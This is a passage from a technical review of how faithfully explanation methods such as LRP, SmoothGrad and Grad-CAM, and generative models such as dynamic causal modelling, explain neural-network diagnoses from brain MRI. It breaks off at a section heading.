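| Measure | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
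| Pallidum, brightness | 11–45% | 1% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 26–48% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 29–59% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 41–72% | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Insular cortex, thickness | 86–99% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 63–86% | 22% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 23–35% | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 8–22% | 2% | 61% | 99% |

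Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, but taking them from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, did not solve the problem. The true positive rate rose from 6 to 65 per cent for the hippocampus but fell from 84 to 8 per cent for the caudate. LRP's maps looked sharper, but their bright areas often extended to both sides of the brain when the target was on only one side. A doctor could easily mistake this pattern for a widespread effect of disease.

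Suppressors might account for some of LRP's false positives, but probably not most, because SmoothGrad also marks suppressors and rarely gave high scores far from the target. However, the test cannot rule out a faint influence spread over the whole brain, because the researchers discarded the lowest 99 per cent of values, which would have removed it.

SmoothGrad was also best at finding white matter lesions, although its maps of individual patients were less sharp than those for single regions. Its brain-age maps overlapped well with the 17 ageing regions, but this check measures only plausibility. The ranking held when the team repeated the analysis with DenseNet, a different type of convolutional network.

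### Photographs and the defence of LRP

The ranking reversed when Siegel and colleagues applied the same methods to a network that recognises objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and used outlines of the objects as the known answer. The popular methods LRP and Grad-CAM scored well, and SmoothGrad scored less well. The team concluded that developers had tuned LRP and Grad-CAM to photographs, in which large objects have sharp edges, and that this tuning does not suit the gradual changes in brightness on a brain scan.

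This explanation is reasonable, but the two tests differed in other ways. Nobody blanked out the objects to check that the network relied on them, and a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. The photograph network also sorted images into categories, whereas most of the brain networks predicted a quantity. A method that ignores evidence against a category may still find the object, but it can easily misrepresent how a network predicted a volume, since a low volume is as informative as a high one.

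LRP's problems also seem to come from particular rules rather than from passing a score back through the network. Its basic rule, which gives the same map as Input × Gradient, did well on brain scans. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that mixing rules across layers gives more faithful maps than any single rule, but the mixtures did worse on these scans. They also note that some rules can give a feature a score even if the network doesn't use it. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the mixtures exaggerate sharp edges and extremely bright or dark voxels, such as those around the ventricles, and discard negative contributions. They have not yet tested these explanations separately, and they consider LRP provisional until someone develops rules for brain MRI.

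A simple programming error is unlikely, because the team used software from researchers close to LRP's inventors, kept its default settings, and thanked two of the method's developers, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, for advice on the implementation. LRP's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply. Some of the best evidence for LRP appeared a few months earlier, from a group that included Klaus-Robert Müller, another of its inventors. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP maps for brain-age networks with standard measurements in 1,855 people. The scores in the maps correlated with most known signs of ageing, and most strongly with ventricle volume (0.69).

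Such correlations are weak evidence that LRP assigns its scores to the right regions. LRP divides up the network's output, so its scores tend to be higher in people with a higher estimated age. If it gave the ventricles a fixed tenth of the total in everyone, regardless of what the network had used, their score would still rise with estimated age. Ventricles also grow with age, so their score would correlate with their size. Hofmann and colleagues warn that even specialists have little intuition for what a relevance map of a brain scan should look like, and that they may notice only what they expect.

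Earlier LRP studies of Alzheimer's disease relied largely on such expectations. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, 2019) trained a network that correctly classified 88 per cent of test scans from 60 people. Its maps highlighted the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which the researchers took as agreement with the medical literature. Munroe and colleagues describe three studies of this kind with the same result. But Böhle and colleagues used a rule that keeps only positive contributions, one of the features that Siegel and colleagues now suspect. Kerstin Ritter is a senior author of both papers.

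Böhle and colleagues set β, the weight of negative contributions, to zero because they reasonably feared that if evidence against the diagnosis counted too, healthy tissue around a small diseased area would cancel its score. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs* instead used a value of 4, citing good results in practice. Without a known answer, researchers have little basis for choosing between such settings other than how the maps look. There is ample independent evidence that Alzheimer's disease affects the hippocampus, and the doubts about LRP concern only whether these networks used it.

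The same uncertainty affects maps that look wrong. In multiple sclerosis, *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* reports that LRP gave high scores around the ventricles, while lesions elsewhere often received no score or a negative one. This could mean that the classifier overlooks lesions, the most visible sign of the disease, or that LRP highlights the edges of the ventricles whether or not the classifier uses them. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) sorts LRP maps into clusters to identify a network's different strategies, so any artefacts in the maps would carry over into the clusters. Awareness of the problem is still uneven. The table of methods in *AI-enabled multimodal neuroimaging for neurotransmitter mapping in normal aging and age-related disease*,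 a 2026 review, gives heavy computation as LRP's weakness and does not mention false positives.

### Maps of brain tumours

Tumours provide a more natural test, because an expert can outline them on the scan. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks to sort MRI slices into three tumour types and no tumour. Two were convolutional and four were transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much each patch should influence the others. Each network classified about 95 per cent of the test images correctly, but accuracy fell to about 91 per cent without the test images that resembled the training data too closely or came from the same patients.

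Experts had outlined the tumour in 165 test images, where it filled 1.6 per cent of the picture on average. In the "pointing game", a map succeeds if its brightest point lies inside the tumour. The best combination of method and network, Grad-CAM on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, succeeded for 25.5 per cent of images, and many others for less than 10 per cent. Asare also measured the share of each map's total score inside the outline, as relevance mass accuracy does. For Grad-CAM and two related methods, this share ranged from a quarter of the chance level to six times chance, and even the best of these maps put only 10 per cent in the tumour. Integrated gradients and LIME, which Asare ran on 40 and 20 images respectively, reached 1.4 to 3 times chance.

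Some of the scores are low because the maps are coarse. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the last layer of a convolutional network may have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 2 per cent of the picture. The average tumour covers about 1.6 per cent. Asare's third measure divides the overlap between the tumour and the brightest fifth of the map by the total area they cover together. Even if the brightest fifth contained the whole tumour, an average-sized tumour would score only about 1.6 / 20, or 0.08. Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-M, the other convolutional network, scored 0.076. Its maps therefore usually included the tumour in a much larger bright area, though the brightest point was inside the tumour in only 14 per cent of images. Such a map could direct a radiologist to the right part of the brain, but it could not show that the network had responded to the tumour itself.

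For some transformers, the maps were wrong in a more basic way. On DINOv2-L, Grad-CAM put about 60 per cent of its total score outside the brain. When Asare blanked out everything except the brain, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With only the background visible, it classified 32 per cent of images correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The network evidently made little use of the areas that the map marked most strongly. Suppressors cannot explain the map either, because removing one that the network needed would have lowered its accuracy.

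Occlusion gave a more believable result for the same network and the same 40 images. It put 8.5 per cent of its total score inside the tumour, compared with 1.3 per cent for Grad-CAM. Covering the tumour changed the network's output, so Grad-CAM had missed something the network used.

A map that misses the tumour may still be faithful, because the network may have relied on something else. Almost all the images without a tumour came from one of the original collections, so a network could partly separate tumour from no tumour by recognising where an image came from. The networks' internal features did contain information about the source. A simple classifier could use them to tell which of two collections a tumour image came from in 82 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for always naming the larger collection. Only 6 of the 165 outlined images did not overlap with the training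 data, so some outputs may also reflect memory of near-identical pictures. Expert outlines therefore cannot distinguish a bad map from a network that uses something other than the tumour. Siegel and colleagues corrected their regional measures to avoid this ambiguity.

Researchers still often judge maps by the outlines. *BrainFusionNet* (2026), which presents a tumour classifier, defines a correct explanation as one that highlights tumour regions consistent with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility, so if a network relied on a shortcut, a map that correctly showed the shortcut would fail, and one that marked the tumour instead would pass. *BrainFusionNet* also treats agreement between LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM as a sign of reliability. But LRP and Grad-CAM agreed about the ventricles in multiple sclerosis, and both did poorly when tested against known answers.

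### Why passing the randomisation test is not enough

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in 2018 that needs no outline. Researchers replace the trained weights of a network's last layer with random numbers and redraw the heatmap, then repeat this with progressively earlier layers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on much that the network learned. Asare applied this test to Grad-CAM on 20 images. After several stages of randomisation, the new maps' correlation with the originals ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, so the method passed. On two of the networks, randomising the last layer alone left a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6, so the part of the map tied to the final decision was smaller in those networks.

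The randomisation test compares a map only with other maps from the same method, never with the tumour or the features that the network used. Suppose a program calculated a perfect heatmap and then moved it three centimetres to the left. Randomising the network would change this map as much as the perfect one, so the program would pass even though its map was wrong for every patient. Grad-CAM on DINOv2-L had a similar result. Its maps changed completely when the network was randomised, but their brightest point fell inside the tumour in only one of the 165 images. So passing the test doesn't show that a method's maps are correct, though failing it is a good reason to reject the method.

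Stability has a similar limitation. Asare added slight random noise to 40 images and compared the maps before and after. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for five of the networks and 0.59 for the sixth, MedSigLIP-448. A doctor has reason to distrust a map that changes so much with noise too faint to matter clinically. But the maps for DINOv2-L were among the most stable, at 0.98, even though they missed the tumour.

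### From artificial targets to patients

SmoothGrad's good results show that it can find the source of a signal that researchers have arranged to come from a known place. In a real data set, a network may learn the type of scanner instead, and a faithful map would then show traces of the scanner. Diseases also tend to affect several regions at once, as Alzheimer's disease affects the hippocampus and the ventricles. The correction that made the first stage a fair test removed this kind of overlap, so researchers have largely not tested how well a method divides credit between regions that change together.

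The researchers also ignored whether the values in a map were positive or negative, so a map could get a perfect score without showing something a doctor would want to know, whether the hippocampus counted for or against a diagnosis.

The tests were run under more favourable conditions than most clinical research. Siegel and colleagues trained most of their single-region networks on more than 36,000 people, whereas Böhle and colleagues had 284. Networks trained on so few people may depend on more erratic features, and SmoothGrad's accuracy on such networks is unknown. The University of Tübingen has begun a three-year project, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, to extend the tests to more types of network and to clinically relevant patterns.

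The gap is widest in psychiatry. Nobody can outline depression on a scan, so known answers come mainly from artificial targets. The targets in the UK Biobank test were much easier to predict than a psychiatric diagnosis. Even for the hardest regional measure, the thickness of part of the insular cortex, the network explained 27 per cent of the variation between people, whereas a depression classifier that is right for 62 per cent of people explains about 6 per cent. The test also used only structural MRI, while many psychiatric classifiers use functional MRI. Their input is often a table of correlations between brain regions, so a known answer would have to be a connection instead of a place.

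## Classification with generative and hybrid models of brain data

Researchers can base a diagnosis on a generative model whose parameters represent features of the brain, such as the strength of a connection between two regions or the tissue that a disease destroys. They can then explain the diagnosis in terms of these parameters rather than voxel by voxel. The quality of the explanation depends on how well the model describes the brain, and a restrictive model may also reduce accuracy.

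### Dynamic causal modelling

Two brain regions whose activity rises and falls together may be connected in either direction, or a third region may drive both. A table of correlations cannot separate these cases. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) tries to do so by fitting equations for how regions drive one another to a person's functional MRI. The first equation describes nerve activity:

dx/dt = (A + u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …) x + C u

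Here x lists the activity of each region, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and u lists the experimental inputs, such as sounds. A contains the fixed connection strengths, each B shows how much one input alters them, and C shows how strongly each input directly drives each region.

Suppose region 1 drives region 2 with a strength of 0.4 per second, and activity in region 2 decays at 0.5 per second. Then dx₂/dt = 0.4x₁ − 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activity in each region. If x₁ stays at 1, x₂ settles at 0.8, where the two terms cancel. If a disease halves the connection strength to 0.2, x₂ settles at 0.4.

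The scanner measures blood oxygen instead of nerve activity, so a second equation links the two:

y = g(x, θₕ) + ε

The function g describes how activity changes blood flow and oxygen, θₕ contains its parameters, and ε is noise. Without using the diagnosis, a program then inverts the model with Bayes' rule to estimate the connection strengths that best explain the recording. It assumes in advance that each strength is probably close to zero, so noisy data give estimates of weak connections.

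### Generative embedding in aphasia

Brodersen, Schofield and colleagues (2011), in *Generative Embedding for Model-Based Classification of fMRI Data*, turned DCM into a diagnostic method with four steps:

1. Fit the same dynamic causal model to each person's recording.
2. Use the estimated connection strengths as that person's features.
3. Train a linear classifier on these features and test it on people left out of training.
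4. Find out which features the classifier relied on, and read them as connections.

The method was tested on 11 people with moderate aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke and on 26 healthy people. In the scanner, participants heard normal speech and speech played backwards, and pressed a button to indicate whether the speaker was male or female. The model had six regions, three in each hemisphere: a structure deep in the brain that relays sound signals, the primary auditory cortex, and the planum temporale, which helps to process speech. The strokes had spared all six. An earlier analysis had compared 512 possible layouts of connections and, without using the diagnoses, picked the one that best balanced fit and simplicity. Each person's 22 features were 20 connection strengths and 2 inputs.

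To avoid leakage, the team selected each region's voxels 37 times, based on their response to sound, leaving out a different participant each time. After each selection they refitted the model to all 37 participants, which made 1,369 fitted models in total. The classifier labelled everyone correctly except one healthy person, a balanced accuracy of 98 per cent. The table compares this result with those from other features of the same recordings.

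| Features given to a linear classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Connection strengths, full model | 98% |
| Connection strengths, left hemisphere only | 81% |
| Connection strengths, no feedback and no links between hemispheres | 77% |
| Connection strengths, right hemisphere only | 59% |
| Correlations between the six regions, three versions | 70–83% |
| Activity of voxels, four versions | 62–80% |

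The 98 per cent is uncertain because there were only eleven patients. A classifier that detects 76 per cent of patients in the long run would still detect all eleven in about one sample in twenty. The patients were also twelve years older than the healthy controls on average, and only one was a woman, compared with 12 of the 26 controls. The rival methods had the same advantage from these differences and did worse, but some of the connections that separated the groups may reflect age or sex instead of aphasia.

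For the fourth step, Brodersen and colleagues trained a version of the classifier with as few features as possible. It selected the same nine almost every time, and those nine alone also gave 98 per cent accuracy. They included every connection from the right hemisphere to the left and none in the opposite direction. This agrees with earlier evidence that language information passes from right to left, and it is much more specific than a highlighted region on a heatmap.

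However, these are still the weights of a discriminative classifier. Only four of the 22 features differed significantly between the groups when tested one at a time, so at least five of the nine did not. The sample may have been too small to show a difference, or some of the connections may be suppressors despite their biological names.

### Connection strengths in schizophrenia

The team aimed to help with psychiatric disorders, but chose aphasia, which a doctor can recognise by talking to the patient, because the diagnosis was certain. Brodersen, Deserno and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting psychiatric spectrum disorders by generative embedding*, applied the method to 41 people with schizophrenia and 42 healthy people, who did a working-memory task with numbers. The model had three regions, one each in the visual, parietal and prefrontal cortex. Classification using the connection strengths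 was 78 per cent accurate, compared with 62 per cent using correlations between the same regions and 55 per cent using activity within them.

A classifier trained on psychiatric diagnoses can at best reproduce them, so Brodersen and colleagues also ran an algorithm that groups people without using data on who is ill. It found two groups, which matched the diagnoses with 71 per cent accuracy. When run on the patients alone, it found three groups, which differed in the severity of negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, although the algorithm had no information about symptoms.

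This check is valuable in psychiatry because it does not depend on the diagnostic label. But the study was a small proof of concept, with 41 patients split into three groups of about 14. The groups would matter to a psychiatrist if they reappeared in new patients and responded differently to treatment.

A later variant, regression DCM, extends the approach to the whole brain. It simplifies the equations to a form of linear regression, so a computer can estimate connections among hundreds of regions in minutes or hours. *Generative models as computational assays for psychiatry* (Frässle, 2023) proposes combining regression DCM with machine learning to infer the disease process in an individual patient, much as a laboratory test measures a substance in the blood.

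### One generative model for each class

A generative model can also make the diagnosis itself, without a discriminative classifier. Huckins and Poldrack did this with hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as a series of jumps between a few unobserved states. In their more successful version, two rules define the model:

P(state i now | state j a moment ago) = Tⱼᵢ

activity now = Wᵢ × activity a moment ago + bᵢ + noise

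T is a table of the probabilities of switching between states, and each state has its own W and b. Poldrack, the volunteer in all the recordings, fasted on Tuesdays and had food and coffee on Thursdays. The researchers fitted one model to each condition and gave each new recording the label of the model under which it was more probable.

In cross-validation, this method was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 75 per cent for the conventional classifier. In a more restricted version, the two models differed only in T, so only the pattern of switching could separate the recordings. With five states, T has 25 entries, few enough for a person to read. The restricted version did about as well in cross-validation, but on the twelve held-out recordings it never exceeded 76 per cent, while the full version reached 94 per cent at its best setting.

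The restricted version did poorly at a second task, identifying which of 100 people a recording came from. It was right for at most about 20 per cent of recordings. Chance would give 1 per cent, but a full model with only one state, and therefore no switching, reached about 90 per cent. Diagnosis also requires comparisons between people, so this result is more relevant to a clinic than the success with coffee. Huckins and Poldrack did not attempt a diagnosis, but they cite a study in which hidden Markov models separated people with schizophrenia from healthy people with 70 to 75 per cent accuracy.

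Even where switching between states was enough, its meaning was unclear. Two of the five states differed in how often they occurred with and without coffee, and both involved strong activity in the salience network, a set of regions that respond to noteworthy events. Caffeine may have changed how Poldrack responded to his surroundings. But it also acts on blood vessels, so it could have altered the signal without a matching change in nerve activity. It is also doubtful that the states are real units of brain activity, because no single number of states fitted best.

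Deep networks can replace these simple equations. Matsubara, Tashiro and Uehara (2017), in *Deep Neural Generative Model of Functional MRI Images for Psychiatric Disorder Diagnosis*, trained a network to recreate each image in a resting-state recording from two ingredients, the person's diagnosis and a few numbers for whatever varies from moment to moment, such as thoughts and movement. To classify someone, the program processes the recording once with the label "patient" and once with the label "healthy". Bayes' rule then turns the difference in fit into a probability:

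log odds of illness = sum over images of (fit as patient − fit as healthy)

The sample had 48 patients with schizophrenia, 46 with bipolar disorder and 117 healthy people. The balanced accuracy was 71 per cent for schizophrenia and 64 per cent for bipolar disorder. A discriminative network that used the same images reached 59 and 53 per cent. The researchers chose each method's settings by its cross-validated accuracy, so all these accuracies are probably too high.

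The model also provides an explanation of each diagnosis, because most of the difference in fit between the two labels is a sum of contributions from individual brain regions. A region contributes to a correct diagnosis if the network recreates its signal better with the right label than with the wrong one. In schizophrenia, the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, contributed most, which agrees with earlier research. In bipolar disorder, no region stood out.

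These contributions closely reflect the actual calculation, but the calculation can count the same evidence more than once. Matsubara and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the thalamus into two regions would give each half a similar influence, so its evidence would count twice. Adding up images over time as if they were independent causes the same problem. Suppose each of 150 images favours illness by 0.05 on the log scale. The total is 7.5, or odds of about 1,800 to 1. If neighbouring images overlap so much that the recording is worth only 15 independent images, the total is 0.75, or odds of about 2 to 1. Doctors should therefore not take such a probability at face value.

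### A generative model of structural scans

Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2025), in *A lightweight generative model for interpretable subject-level prediction*, avoid deep networks altogether. They describe a structural MRI with one equation:

t = m + x w_G + η

Here t is the brightness of every voxel, m is a baseline image, and x is 1 for a patient and 0 for a healthy person. The generative map w_G shows how much the disease changes each voxel on average, and η is all other variation between scans. Traditional comparisons of patients and healthy people use the same equation but treat the voxels as unrelated, so they cannot diagnose individuals well.

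The new method adds a covariance C, which describes how voxels vary together in η. For 100,000 voxels, C has about five billion separate entries, far too many to estimate. The method therefore builds C from a limited number of patterns, such as an overall brightening of the image, plus independent noise in each voxel. The user has to choose only the number of patterns.

Bayes' rule then inverts the model:

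p(x = 1 | t) = σ(w_D · t + w₀), where w_D = C⁻¹ w_G

The function σ converts a score into a probability, and w₀ includes the base rate of the disease. The model thus has two maps, w_G for the effect of the disease and w_D for calculating the diagnosis. In the noisier version of the two-region example, w_G is (1, 0) and w_D is proportional to (2, −1).

A doctor can follow the calculation without looking at w_D, because it is equivalent to finding the most probable way to split the scan into the baseline brain, some amount of the disease effect and the person's own peculiarities. The program can also subtract the disease effect while keeping the peculiarities, to show how the patient's brain might look in health.

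The map w_G is limited as an explanation of a particular output. The program estimates it one voxel at a time, so it would be the same even if C were badly wrong and the diagnoses poor. Mauri and colleagues criticise activation patterns for staying the same whichever areas a classifier uses, as long as its predictions are accurate. This objection partly applies to their own map, although w_G is at least used in the calculation.

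They also tested the method on Alzheimer's disease, with 100 patients whose average age was 77 and 336 healthy people whose average age was 44. Classifying everyone as healthy would have given an accuracy of 77 per cent. When the model included age as a separate cause of brain changes, its accuracy was 88.1 per cent, and w_G highlighted the hippocampus in particular. Without age, accuracy was 87.4 per cent, but the disease map largely showed ageing. Leaving out age made the map misleading but hardly affected accuracy, so high accuracy is not evidence that such a map is correct.

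The method also assumes that the condition causes the changes in the scan. This is reasonable for Alzheimer's disease, which destroys brain tissue. In psychiatry, unusual features of the brain may instead help cause the symptoms, and Mauri and colleagues exclude that case because a region marked in w_G might then have no causal link to the condition. Preprocessing can also hide effects. In the ageing experiments, their software stretched every brain to fit a standard shape, which removed much of the shrinkage they wanted to show.

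### Deviations from a healthy norm

A normative model describes only healthy people. It predicts the value of a brain measure from age and sex, and a patient's result is the distance from that prediction:

deviation = (measured value − expected value) / spread among healthy people

If part of a man's cortex is 2.2 millimetres thick, the expected value at his age is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, his deviation score is −2. That part of his cortex is thinner than in about 98 per cent of healthy men his age. A doctor can check this, and the approach allows for patients with the same diagnosis differing from the norm in different ways.

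In *NormMoX*, Masrur and Deligianni (2026) based an autism classifier on deviations from norms for brain measures. They took the norms from large groups of healthy people outside the study and adjusted them to each site using scans of local controls. The data came from 1,035 ABIDE participants, 505 of them autistic. Each participant had 185 measures of thickness and volume from structural MRI and 136 correlations between brain networks from functional MRI. One set of small neural networks turns the structural deviations into a score for autism, and another does the same for the functional deviations. NormMoX is a hybrid model because a discriminative step follows the normative one.

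A last formula combines the evidence from functional MRI, e_F, with the evidence from structural MRI, e_S:

score = b + log(π₀ + π_F exp(e_F) + π_S exp(e_S) + π_B exp(e_F + e_S))

The four weights π stand for evidence in neither type of scan, in functional MRI only, in structural MRI only, and in both. Strong evidence in one type of scan therefore raises the score even if the other looks typical. If someone has no functional scan, the program sets e_F to zero.

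NormMoX reached an AUC of 0.728, and 0.711 on sites left out of training, though each new site first had to supply its own scans of healthy people. Its balanced accuracy of 66 per cent is no better than usual for autism classifiers. Using deviations from the norms instead of the raw measures raised the AUC of a logistic regression only from 0.682 to 0.691. Two deep networks that combined the scans in other ways reached 0.708 and 0.711, and the paper does not list NormMoX's advantage over them among the statistically significant differences.

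The explanations come from integrated gradients, with the typical brain as the baseline. Masrur and Deligianni tested them more thoroughly than most, although none of their tests rules out suppressors. Resetting the 30 highest-ranked inputs to typical values lowered the AUC by 0.064 more than resetting 30 random ones, which is evidence of faithfulness. Maps from different rounds of training had a correlation of 0.75. Shuffling the diagnoses left only 3 to 4 per cent of the attribution.

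With a threshold that about 5 per cent of controls exceed for each type of scan, the model flagged 29 per cent of autistic participants and 9 per cent of controls. Neither scan was clearly atypical in the other 71 per cent of autistic participants, so there was little to explain. Listing each person's deviations would not help much, because about 16 of a healthy person's 321 measures should fall outside the range that contains 95 per cent of healthy people.

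### Accuracy on the same data

These studies allow some direct comparisons between generative or hybrid models and conventional methods:

| Task | Generative or hybrid model | Best conventional rival |
|---|---|---|
| Aphasia, 37 people | 98% | 83% |
| Schizophrenia, 83 people | 78% | 62% |
| Schizophrenia, 165 people | 71% | 68% |
| Bipolar disorder, 163 people | 64% | 62% |
| Coffee or no coffee, 59 recordings of one person | about 80% | 75% |
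| Identifying one person among 100 | about 90% | nearly 100% |

The generative models usually perform best, but the researchers who developed them ran every comparison, and only the second schizophrenia study and the bipolar disorder study included deep discriminative networks. The samples were also small, which favours models with strong built-in assumptions.

Mauri and colleagues showed how the advantage depends on sample size. They trained their model and a leading convolutional network to estimate age from up to 7,800 scans in UK Biobank. Their model was generally more accurate with up to 2,600 training scans, and the network was more accurate beyond that. The model's rigid form kept it from learning chance patterns when data were scarce but limited its accuracy when there were more. Part of its lead may have arisen because their copy of the network did not always match the performance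 its designers had reported. Most collections of scans for a particular disease cover no more than 1,000 to 3,000 people, so the results for smaller samples are the relevant ones for many diagnoses.

More complicated generative models are not necessarily more accurate. When trained on 100 to 400 scans, a deep generative network estimated age less accurately than the simple model, probably because the network cannot be inverted exactly. But in another sample, allowing the effect of age to follow a curve instead of a straight line reduced the simple model's average error from 4.73 to 4.36 years.

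The main drawback of generative models of functional MRI may be that researchers have to discard detail before fitting them. In the identification task, the best conventional method used 512 regions, whereas the hidden Markov models had to use averages over 7 or 17 networks because a recording contains too few images to fit a larger model. On those averages, the generative model did better. The dynamic causal models covered only three or six regions, so they could not have found signs of illness elsewhere in the brain.

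### When a parameter describes the brain

A connection strength estimated by DCM can explain an illness only if the model's equations are roughly right. DCM's equation for nerve activity is a simple approximation. Koppe, Toutounji and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems via generative recurrent neural networks* that linear models cannot produce some behaviour that theories of the brain rely on, such as switching between several stable states. They also found nonlinear structure in recordings from a working-memory task that a linear model missed. If patients and healthy people differ in such nonlinear behaviour, a model that cannot represent it may misrepresent the difference as a change in some connection.

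A model can fit data well without capturing the dynamics that produced it. Koppe and colleagues trained networks on data from the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system. One network reproduced the chaos and had an average squared error of 2.48. Another wrongly learned a simple repeating loop, but its error was only 1.4. The correct model had the larger error because two chaotic series soon drift apart even when they come from the same equations.

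Accurate diagnosis doesn't show that a model is right. In the aphasia study, a biologically implausible model without feedback or links between the hemispheres still classified 77 per cent of people correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the full model. The difference is some evidence for the full model, but the reduced models also gave the classifier fewer features, which could have lowered accuracy. The strokes also lay outside the six modelled regions, so an apparently weak connection between two regions could instead reflect lost input from damaged tissue that the model left out.

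The parameter must also be identifiable, meaning that the data can determine its value. Suppose the signal in a region depends on the connection strength multiplied by the response of the blood vessels. A strength of 0.4 with a response of 1 then gives the same signal as a strength of 0.2 with a response of 2. DCM separates the two with prior assumptions about blood flow, while regression DCM replaces the blood-flow equations with a simpler standard response. But Kobeleva and colleagues note that narrowed arteries and some antipsychotic drugs alter the fMRI signal. A connection could therefore appear weak because of arterial disease in a stroke patient, or because of medication in someone with schizophrenia.

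Kobeleva and colleagues recommend a test called parameter recovery. Researchers simulate recordings with known connection strengths, fit the model to them and check whether it recovers those strengths. The test can reveal parameters that the data cannot determine, but it cannot show that real brains follow the model's equations, because the simulated recordings are generated from those equations.

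Finally, a parameter can describe a patient only if it is stable from one scan to the next. In *Test-retest reliability of regression dynamic causal modeling*, Frässle and Stephan (2022) examined this in 45 people who had the same scans twice. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation between people that persists from one session to the next. Averaged over all connections, it was between 0.24 and 0.42 for the various tasks and lower at rest. By convention, values below 0.4 are poor. Strong connections had good to excellent reliability, and earlier studies of classical DCM with fewer regions also reported good reproducibility overall.

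Low reliability also weakens a connection's measured correlation with a diagnosis. By the formula that Winter and colleagues used to correct for unreliable diagnoses, a connection with a reliability of 0.3 and a true correlation of 0.4 with an illness would show a correlation of only about 0.22. Group averages don't reveal this problem. Frässle and Stephan found that average connection strengths were highly consistent between sessions, so a group map could stay the same while the estimates for an individual patient changed considerably. The whole pattern of connections did identify individuals with high accuracy, which suggests that a classifier can use many unreliable parameters together. But a doctor who wants to tell a patient that a particular connection is weak needs a reliable estimate of that connection.

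Kobeleva and colleagues nevertheless argue for combining biophysical models with classifiers, which they call decoding models. Researchers usually judge a biophysical model by how well it reproduces the signal, and a decoding model by how well it predicts a diagnosis or outcome. When a decoding model uses the biophysical model's parameters as inputs, those parameters can be judged in both ways. Biophysical models can have anything from a single parameter for the whole brain to thousands of connection strengths. One way to reduce the number is to allow connections only where anatomy shows a nerve pathway. This leaves fewer parameters to estimate, which can improve predictions, and makes each parameter easier to interpret.

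In stroke, for example, a classifier could take the connection strengths from a simulated treatment, such as magnetic stimulation of one region, and predict how well the patient would recover. Kobeleva and colleagues add that such a system should outperform simpler measures, such as the amount of shrinkage on a structural scan. The aphasia study compared generative embedding only with other uses of functional MRI. A structural scan can show stroke damage directly and would have been a much harder baseline to beat. Structural scans are less informative for depression or schizophrenia, so a biophysical model has more room to improve the diagnosis, but its parameters cannot be checked against visible damage.

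## Explanation by intervention on images, networks and brains

A model can estimate that a connection in a patient's brain is weak, but researchers have to change the connection and observe the effect to learn whether the weakness matters. To explain a diagnosis in this interventionist sense, they can change something in the scan, the deep network or the brain itself, but the evidence applies only to the system they changed.

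| What researchers change | What they observe | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The scan | The classifier's output | The classifier responds to the edited feature |
| A feature inside the network | The classifier's output | The network uses that feature to reach its output |
| A region in a simulated brain | Simulated activity | The change would have this effect if the model is right |
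| A region in a patient's brain | Symptoms | The region helps to cause the symptoms |

### The smallest edit and the removal of the disease

Occlusion, which covers part of a scan, is a crude intervention. Munroe and colleagues describe a gentler one, the Swap Test, which pastes patches of a patient's scan into a healthy person's scan and measures how the classifier's output changes. A counterfactual image is made by altering the patient's whole scan just enough to change the classifier's label.

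In the two-region example, region 1 records the disease plus a nuisance (x₁ = z + n), and region 2 records only the nuisance (x₂ = n). The classifier x₁ − x₂ gives the patient with the scan (3, 2) a score of 1 and healthy people a score of −1. The smallest edit that changes the patient's score to −1 lowers region 1 by one and raises region 2 by one, which gives the scan (2, 3). This edit correctly shows that the classifier compares the two regions, but region 2 is healthy, and raising it would not help the patient.

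To work out how this person's scan would look without the disease, researchers need a model of what causes what. Here it consists of the equations for x₁ and x₂. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model*, set out the standard calculation, which has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer whatever the disease does not determine. Since z = 1 and x₁ = 3, the nuisance n is 2.
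2. Action: set the disease to its healthy value, z = −1, and leave n alone.
3. Prediction: run the equations again, which gives x₁ = −1 + 2 = 1 and x₂ = 2.

The scan goes from (3, 2) to (1, 2), so only the diseased region changes. Both edited scans have a score of −1, so the score does not indicate which one shows how the patient's brain would look if healthy.

Requiring a realistic image does not help either. It would rule out (2.5, 2.5), which lies on the border between the two labels, because nobody in the example has a score of 0. But it would still allow (2, 3), which is exactly the scan that a different person, healthy and with a nuisance of 3, would have.

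The causal model has to come partly from outside the scans. Suppose the difference between the regions causes the illness, rather than the illness causing the difference. The scans and diagnoses would look the same, but relieving the illness by some other means would leave the scan at (3, 2). As with the model that Mauri and colleagues fitted to structural scans, assuming that the illness causes the changes is safer for Alzheimer's disease than for depression.

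### A network that edits its own scans

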